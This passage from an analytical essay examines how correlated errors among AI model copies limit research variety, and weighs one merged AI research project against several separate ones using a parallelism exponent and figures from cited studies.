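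Another option is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how readily a model picks a less likely next word. Jiang and colleagues doubled it from 1 to 2, using a sampling method meant to keep the text coherent, and 61% of response pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that people who compared this sampling method with ordinary ones never found its output more varied, so we can infer little about other methods from its failure. A more basic reason to doubt that raising the temperature helps is that it acts on one word at a time, and a model can express the same idea in many different words. Kim, Garg and colleagues also cite a 2024 study, by a different Wu from the one who tested surgical teams, in which neither temperature nor prompting restored variety to the code that a model wrote.

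A company can also divide copies into isolated groups, as Zollman's result might suggest. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, isolation preserved more distinct answers to the math problems, but the isolated teams were no more accurate than teams that debated. Isolation had little effect on the multiple-choice exams, where the copies mostly agreed before communicating, so there were few differences for isolation to preserve.

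A company that lets its copies see fewer colleagues at a time will mostly slow convergence, not prevent it. If each colleague's answer that a copy reads removes the same small share of the remaining disagreement, only the total number of answers it reads should matter. A copy that reads two colleagues' answers in each of six rounds should then end up about as conformist as one that reads four in each of three. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with 30 copies on the math problems, and agreement was between 0.59 and 0.63 either way. The delay may still be enough if a good but unpopular approach needs only a few more weeks to show results.

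### Changing the weights

None of those remedies corrects a false belief stored in the weights. The company needs models with different weights for that, which it can get by fine-tuning (training a finished model further) or by adding models from other families.

There is little direct evidence on how much specialized fine-tuning helps restore variety. The closest evidence comes from pairs of related models studied by Kim, Garg and colleagues. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which can also process images, chose the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. Meta had built the image model from an existing language model, and adding image processing evidently did little to change its mistakes. But in the collection of 349 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, pairs with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer only 7.6 percentage points more often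 than other pairs. Related models can therefore be nearly identical in their mistakes or almost as different as unrelated models, so the company would have to measure how much its own models differ.

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the effect of mixing model families by comparing teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models to teams of Qwen alone. Mixing raised the ceiling on the effective number from 1.8 to 2.9 on the math problems, from 1.2 to 1.9 on one exam and from 1.2 to 1.8 on the other. They conclude that, of everything they tried, only mixing families raises the ceiling.

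That conclusion is too strong, because Qwen teams were the most uniform before any mixing. On the second exam, a set of graduate-level science questions, the mixture did no better than teams of Llama alone or Ministral alone, which also had a ceiling of about 1.8. On the first exam, the mixture had a higher ceiling, 1.9 compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for those teams. Mixing families can help, but some of the apparent benefit comes from replacing Qwen with models that disagree more among themselves.

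Each added model family also brings less benefit than the last, with most of the possible gain coming from the first one or two additions. Suppose all models are equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 between copies of one model and 0.3 between different models. A company with one model then has the equivalent of at most 2 independent judges, however many copies it runs. That limit rises to 2.5 with two models, 2.9 with five, and 3.3 with an unlimited number.

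### What variety costs

Giving each copy a different direction adds almost no overhead. The copies keep the same weights and can share every result. They can also load one stored cache of the project notes if each copy's direction comes after the notes in its prompt.

Different weights make the copies less interchangeable. A model can't use another model's cache without translation, which has been unreliable so far. The company can't average the weight changes of unrelated models either, so the kind of merging Hinton describes is possible only within a model family. Each family also needs its own safety tests.

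Today these losses are modest, because working copies exchange text anyway. Most of the saving on onboarding also remains. In the earlier example of 1,000 copies that all need the same notes, five model families would process the notes five times instead of once, still far fewer than 1,000. The losses would be much larger if merging worked as well as Patel imagines, because merging would then be the most efficient way to share knowledge, and different families could not use it with each other.

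Lower ability is probably a larger drawback. A company that trains two leading models from scratch has less compute for each, and a company that adds a competitor's model may have to accept a weaker one. Fine-tuned variants are much cheaper to make, but they may also be much more alike.

Withholding information has a different drawback, which is that it delays warnings about faults. Suppose a company splits 1,000 copies into ten groups that report to each other only on Fridays. On Monday, one group discovers that the data loader skips a tenth of the data. The other 900 copies then run faulty experiments until Friday. The company could have groups report faults at once and withhold only their opinions about which approaches look promising, since those opinions lead everyone to the same approach. But someone would have to sort the reports, and a result that discredits an approach may also reveal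 a fault.

Which remedy is worth its drawbacks depends on whether the company needs more variety in the copies' ideas or in their judgment. Wen's nine copies had varied ideas despite identical weights, and an outside score corrected their judgment. If a project has no such score, assigning the copies different directions will still vary their work, but they may all overrate the same bad result. The company then needs human judges or models with different weights.

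### Whether models can be more varied than people

Trammell suggests that developers might eventually make copies more varied than a human team. That depends on how much control developers have over the copies. They can choose what each model learns, what information each copy has about the project and what it tries next, and they can discard versions that turn out badly. A manager can't give an experienced engineer a different education or make her forget a discouraging result. Shulman's experiment, which gives copies of one mind thousands of different educations, also relies on developers having this control.

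Wen's experiment supports part of this. Copies took up assigned directions they probably would not have chosen, and kept pursuing different approaches for days. Employers can assign directions to people too, but a person who doubts the assignment may return to a favorite method or leave. The extra metaphors that appeared only in lists are also encouraging, because they suggest a model has more ideas than its usual answers reveal.

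The evidence is much weaker for differences in judgment. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models from many developers. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer in most cases. But those developers weren't trying to make their models differ. They were largely competing on similar tests, and probably trained on much of the same public text. A developer that wanted variety could leave different subjects or schools of thought out of each model's training, or reward answers that its other models wouldn't give. None of the studies above tried this, so they don't show how different such models would become or how much ability they would lose.

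## What the answer implies for one large project against several smaller ones

Suppose a government or an investor controls enough chips to run a million copies and supply them with experiments. It could put everything into one project, or set up four equal projects that share nothing with each other. Each of the four would have a quarter of the copies and a quarter of the chips for experiments. If λ is the same for small and large projects, each would move at (1/4)^λ of the single project's speed:

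| λ | Speed of each separate project | Time to match two years of the single project's work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 2.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4 years |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 5.7 years |
| 1 | 0.25 | 8 years |

The times in the last column hold even if better AI speeds up later research. In Jones's equation, the smaller project passes through the same levels of software quality as the larger one and is slower by the same factor at each level.

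The return to merging therefore rises with λ. Merging the four projects doubles research speed at λ = 0.5 and quadruples it at λ = 1. The case for concentrating compute is stronger if copies lose less than people do from working in parallel.

But the gain from merging depends on λ at the size the projects have already reached. In the earlier example of the modest claim, copies lose nothing up to 1,000 workers and then follow the human exponent of 0.5. In that case, merging four projects of 250,000 copies each would double their speed, as it would for people. λ may keep falling as the population of AI researchers grows because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests, they could take on the most easily divided tasks first. If λ were 0.9 up to 100,000 copies and 0.3 beyond that, merging four projects of 25,000 copies each would make research 3.5 times as fast, while merging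 four projects of 250,000 each would make it only 1.5 times as fast.

The exponents of 0.1 to 0.44 implied by Forethought's interviews are probably too low for estimating the gain from a merger, because they describe adding labor without a matching increase in chips for experiments, and a merger combines both. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The answer to the last question should be close to the gain from merging two equal projects. If managers expected 1.6 times as much progress from doubling both, the exponent λ would be about 0.68, and merging four equal projects would make research about 2.6 times as fast.

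### One training run instead of four

The merged project also trains its leading model only once. Suppose a training run takes 10% of all the chips. The single project has 90% left for research. Each of the four projects starts with 25%, spends 10% on a model of the same size and has 15% left. That is a sixth of what the single project has, compared with a quarter before training is counted. Each smaller project's speed relative to the single project falls from 0.50 to 0.41 at λ = 0.5, and from 0.25 to 0.17 at λ = 1. This saving doesn't depend on how well copies coordinate, and four projects could get much of it by training one model together.

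Large training runs may also get more out of the same discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms made pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until a project runs out of training compute to use them. A project with a quarter of a larger project's compute would then stop improving at a sixteenth of the larger project's capability, by their measure, instead of a quarter.

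But a project with a quarter of the leader's compute still works at a large scale, so it would probably lose much less than that. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the estimates. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their companies kept building larger ones. A smaller project might then find methods that suit its own size.

### More copies than one project can use

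A limit on how many copies a project can use at once can remove the benefit of merging. Suppose the limit is 200,000 with a project's current tools. Four projects with 250,000 copies apiece would each use 200,000 and leave 50,000 idle. If they merged and kept the same tools, the new project would still use 200,000 and leave 800,000 idle, so it would move no faster than each of the four did.

The four separate projects use 800,000 copies between them, which is a gain only if they do different work and share the results. If they all run the same experiments or keep their findings secret, each makes only as much progress as 200,000 copies can, and the merged project makes that much too.

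Merging still helps projects that are well below the ceiling. With λ at 0.75, merging four projects of 50,000 copies each makes research 2.8 times as fast. Merging four projects of 100,000 copies each makes it 1.7 times as fast, because the merged project can use only half its copies. The project could use the idle copies' chips for more experiments or a larger training run, if it has worthwhile experiments to run.

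Whether a merger raises the ceiling depends on what causes the ceiling. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people can do limit research, so the ceiling is proportional to the number of human researchers. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and each company has 1,000 researchers. With the substitution between tasks that Tadepalli assumes, unlimited compute would let each company do the work of about 370,000 researchers, and four merged companies could do the work of about 1.5 million. But the model omits the kind of coordination losses among people that Brooks described.

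If the limit comes from experiments that must happen in sequence, neither one large project nor several smaller ones can shorten that sequence. One project with enough chips can follow four different lines of research at once, just as four separate projects can.

If coordination causes the ceiling, the merged project could split into four divisions that exchange only their results, and so use 800,000 copies, as the separate companies do. A coordination ceiling is therefore a reason not to run a million copies as one team, but not necessarily a reason to have four companies. In 1985 Williamson asked why large firms don't generally leave their divisions alone in this way, stepping in only when it would help, and answered that head office cannot credibly promise to step in only then. Divisions run by copies might not resent interference as people do, but a head office that interfered too often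 could still make all four follow the same bad plan.

### Losses inside a project and duplication between projects

The value of λ alone doesn't determine whether four projects do more in total than one, because two papers on AI research apply λ to different groups. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives each company its own algorithms and applies λ to the research effort inside that company. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies it to the total number of researchers. Merging companies changes how much the same researchers achieve in the first paper's version, while in the second's, a million copies have the same effect whether they work for one company or four.

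To separate losses inside a project from duplication between projects, let λ cover only the losses from coordinating a large organization, and let D be the amount of different work the four projects do, measured in projects. D is 1 if they all do the same work and 4 if nothing overlaps. If they share their results, their total progress relative to the single project is D × (1/4)^λ. Separate projects therefore do better if D is greater than 4^λ, which is 2 at λ = 0.5, about 2.8 at 0.75 and 4 at 1.

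The earlier example of 200 ideas shows how large D might be. Suppose each project picks 50 of the 200 at random and avoids testing any of them twice. Without seeing each other's choices, the four projects run 200 tests but cover only about 137 different ideas, so D is about 2.7. A single project with one list could run the same number of tests and cover all 200. The total progress of the four projects, relative to the single project, would be:

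| λ from coordination alone | All do the same work (D = 1) | Random choices (D = 2.7) | No overlap (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Copying probably shifts both λ and D in favor of merging. It raises λ within a project by making coordination easier. It may also lower D between projects, because four companies relying on copies of similar models are likely to test similar ideas. In Wen's experiment with nine copies of Claude, those that started without different directions soon converged on a few approaches. Four companies using such copies without knowing each other's plans could converge in the same way, while a single company could assign different directions.

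This also shows why a low measured λ doesn't automatically favor splitting a project. Splitting avoids some of the loss if copies keep interrupting each other or editing the same code, but not if they all have the same idea, because they will still have it after the split. To know how much a split could recover, researchers would need to record how much work a group duplicates as well as its total output.

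The choice between one large project and several smaller ones also depends on the research problems available. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) argues that large resources are more useful when researchers can try several approaches to a problem in parallel than when each step depends on the last. Four projects have more chance of doing different work if there are many promising approaches, but are likely to duplicate each other's work if there is only one.

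Duplicated research is sometimes useful. A second company that repeats an experiment with its own code may find that the first result came from a fault, such as a data loader that skipped a tenth of the data. But most experiments don't need four independent checks, and a single project can repeat an experiment when necessary.

Publishing results would reduce duplication without a merger, but only after the experiments finish. If four companies all start the same three-month experiment, publishing the results afterward saves none of that time, so they would have to share their plans as well. Publishing would also let companies benefit more from each other's discoveries. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), research in one part of the economy makes research in other parts more productive. A company that keeps its discoveries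 secret limits that effect to its own work.

### Separate models and separate owners

Four companies may train four different models, whose judgments would be less alike than those of copies of one model. A single project could also train four models, or keep all four after a merger, so the benefit depends more on having different models than on who owns them.

In the earlier example, errors have a correlation of 0.5 between copies of one model and 0.3 between different models. One company with one model has the equivalent of at most two independent judges. Four companies with one model each could reach about 2.9 if they pooled their judgments, but if they share nothing, each still has at most two. A merger that keeps all four models gives the new company 2.9, while a merger that keeps only the best model lowers the total to two.

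The benefit of four models would be small if they made very similar mistakes, and models from different companies often do. Training four leading models also costs more than training one. The merged project could instead use its best model for most of the work and keep the cheaper models for review.

Separate owners offer a different protection, because one management's bad decision doesn't commit the whole field. Suppose each of four companies has a 60% chance of choosing the right approach to an important problem. If their choices are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one company is right. But suppose that in one case out of five, an error shared by all their models leads every company to reject the right approach, and in the other cases each company has a 75% chance of choosing it. Each company still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is right falls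 to about 80%.

A single project could match that by backing the same four choices, but its managers would have to be willing to keep funding approaches they think will fail. Separate companies keep several approaches going without a common plan, since one company can continue after the others have given up.

### How large the firms would grow

*What fully automated firms will look like* uses Coase's theory to argue that AI companies would become much larger than today's companies. Patel points out that firms stayed small 500 years ago because they had no practical way to run dozens of offices with thousands of staff. Firms grew as organizing work inside them got easier. Copies that exchange internal states would make this much easier still, and a firm that can copy any worker it needs has less reason to pay another firm's markup.

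But AI could also make it cheaper to buy work from other firms, by helping to compare suppliers, negotiate contracts and check the results. Firms would grow only if the cost of doing the work themselves fell by more. If two companies rent the same model, their copies could understand each other about as well as copies inside one company, though the companies would still want to keep some things secret.

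Research is harder to buy than most work. The economist Kenneth Arrow noted in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what an idea is worth before seeing it, and doesn't need to pay for it afterward. This favors large research companies, because one division can share an idea with another without selling it. So Patel's conclusion may be more plausible for research than for companies in general, even though no one has yet shown that copies can exchange internal states on the scale he imagines.

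Patel doesn't conclude that one firm would inevitably absorb the whole economy, and he takes his reason from the writer Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Branwen argues that a company can plan quickly and in detail, but its internal measures of success may be wrong, so it also needs a slower outside test that it can't overrule, such as profit or bankruptcy. Relying on that test alone would be a terrible way to run a company, because bankruptcy gives one piece of feedback on perhaps billions of decisions and doesn't show which were mistakes.

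Branwen's example from AI is a DeepMind system that learned to play team capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. Each agent learned from frequent rewards during a match, such as points for flags, but an agent could collect many points while playing in a way that helped the other team win. DeepMind therefore trained a population of 30 agents and, after sets of matches, replaced weak agents with altered versions of those that won. The points taught the agents quickly, and selecting agents by wins corrected the rewards when they were misleading.

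A research project has similar measures. Copies can improve scores on small experiments and benchmarks for months without making the next large model more useful. Competition between projects can expose this, because the company with the misleading scores falls behind. A single project would also find out when its large model fails or disappoints customers, but it would have no other project to compare itself with. If its model improved by 20% in a year, nobody could see that a different approach would have improved it by 40%.

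A large project could create some of this competition internally. Patel suggests giving departments more money, compute and workers when they perform well. This would work best when head office can judge departments by a finished result, such as the cost of training a model to a fixed standard. It would work less well if head office judged them by how promising their plans looked, because a manager with the same weights as the workers might share their mistaken preferences.

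Branwen's argument doesn't show that four is the right number of projects, either. The Quake system had 30 agents and repeated the process many times. Four companies that each complete one or two large training runs a year provide few comparisons, so the winner may just have been lucky.

### Researchers who do not leave

Some human researchers quit and start rivals, which also limits how large a project can grow. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One of the teams that Patel suggests copying, the "Traitorous Eight," left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to set up a competitor.

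Trammell expects that AI models won't be tempted to take what they learn to a competitor, and says that some models of economic growth imply this would help technological development tremendously. A plausible reason is that a company gets less from research if its employees can do so, and it may then spend less on research or withhold information from its own staff. If its researchers can't leave, it can give every copy access to everything and keep more of the benefit. This would raise the return to research for small and large companies alike, but a large company has more copies that can use each result.

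People who change jobs also spread knowledge. A researcher who moves to another company brings a sense of which approaches are worth trying and which ones failed, including failures that were never published. If AI researchers don't move, separate projects are more likely to repeat each other's failures. So the loyalty that Trammell describes could make every project more productive but also increase the disadvantage of keeping them separate.

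Patel expects secrecy to become more valuable once companies can copy workers cheaply. Competitors can then have equally skilled workers, so a company's main advantage is its knowledge and data. Separate projects would therefore have a stronger reason to share nothing, and merging brings the largest gain in speed when projects would otherwise share nothing.

### A single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should combine their work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. According to the paper, combining compute should speed up development, but more bureaucracy and less innovation could make a single project slower. The paper does not estimate the net effect on speed.

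Copies could reduce the bureaucracy inside the research organization, since they need less training and supervision. They wouldn't necessarily reduce the time government officials take to approve a budget or a large experiment. A single large project may also still be less innovative than several smaller ones, unless it deliberately keeps different models and lines of research.

Forethought also rejects the claim that economies of scale make a single project inevitable. Expensive training runs push toward fewer projects, but not necessarily toward one. Suppose training a leading model costs $50 billion and the market for such models is worth $120 billion a year. Two companies could each earn $60 billion and cover the cost of training one model a year. A single project would save $50 billion by training only one model, so having two would be efficient only if the second company added innovation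 worth at least that much. Forethought thinks, with great uncertainty, that centralization would probably be harmful overall because of the danger of concentrated power. A high return to pooling compute would not remove that danger.

Forethought suggests one arrangement that would combine a single project with several companies. The central project would do only pretraining and safety testing, and would share models close to its best with companies that could develop them further and sell access. Forethought proposes this to limit the central project's power, but the arrangement would also avoid paying for several large training runs while leaving the companies free to pursue different research. However, because the companies would all start from the same weights, their models would probably share more mistakes than models each company trained from scratch.
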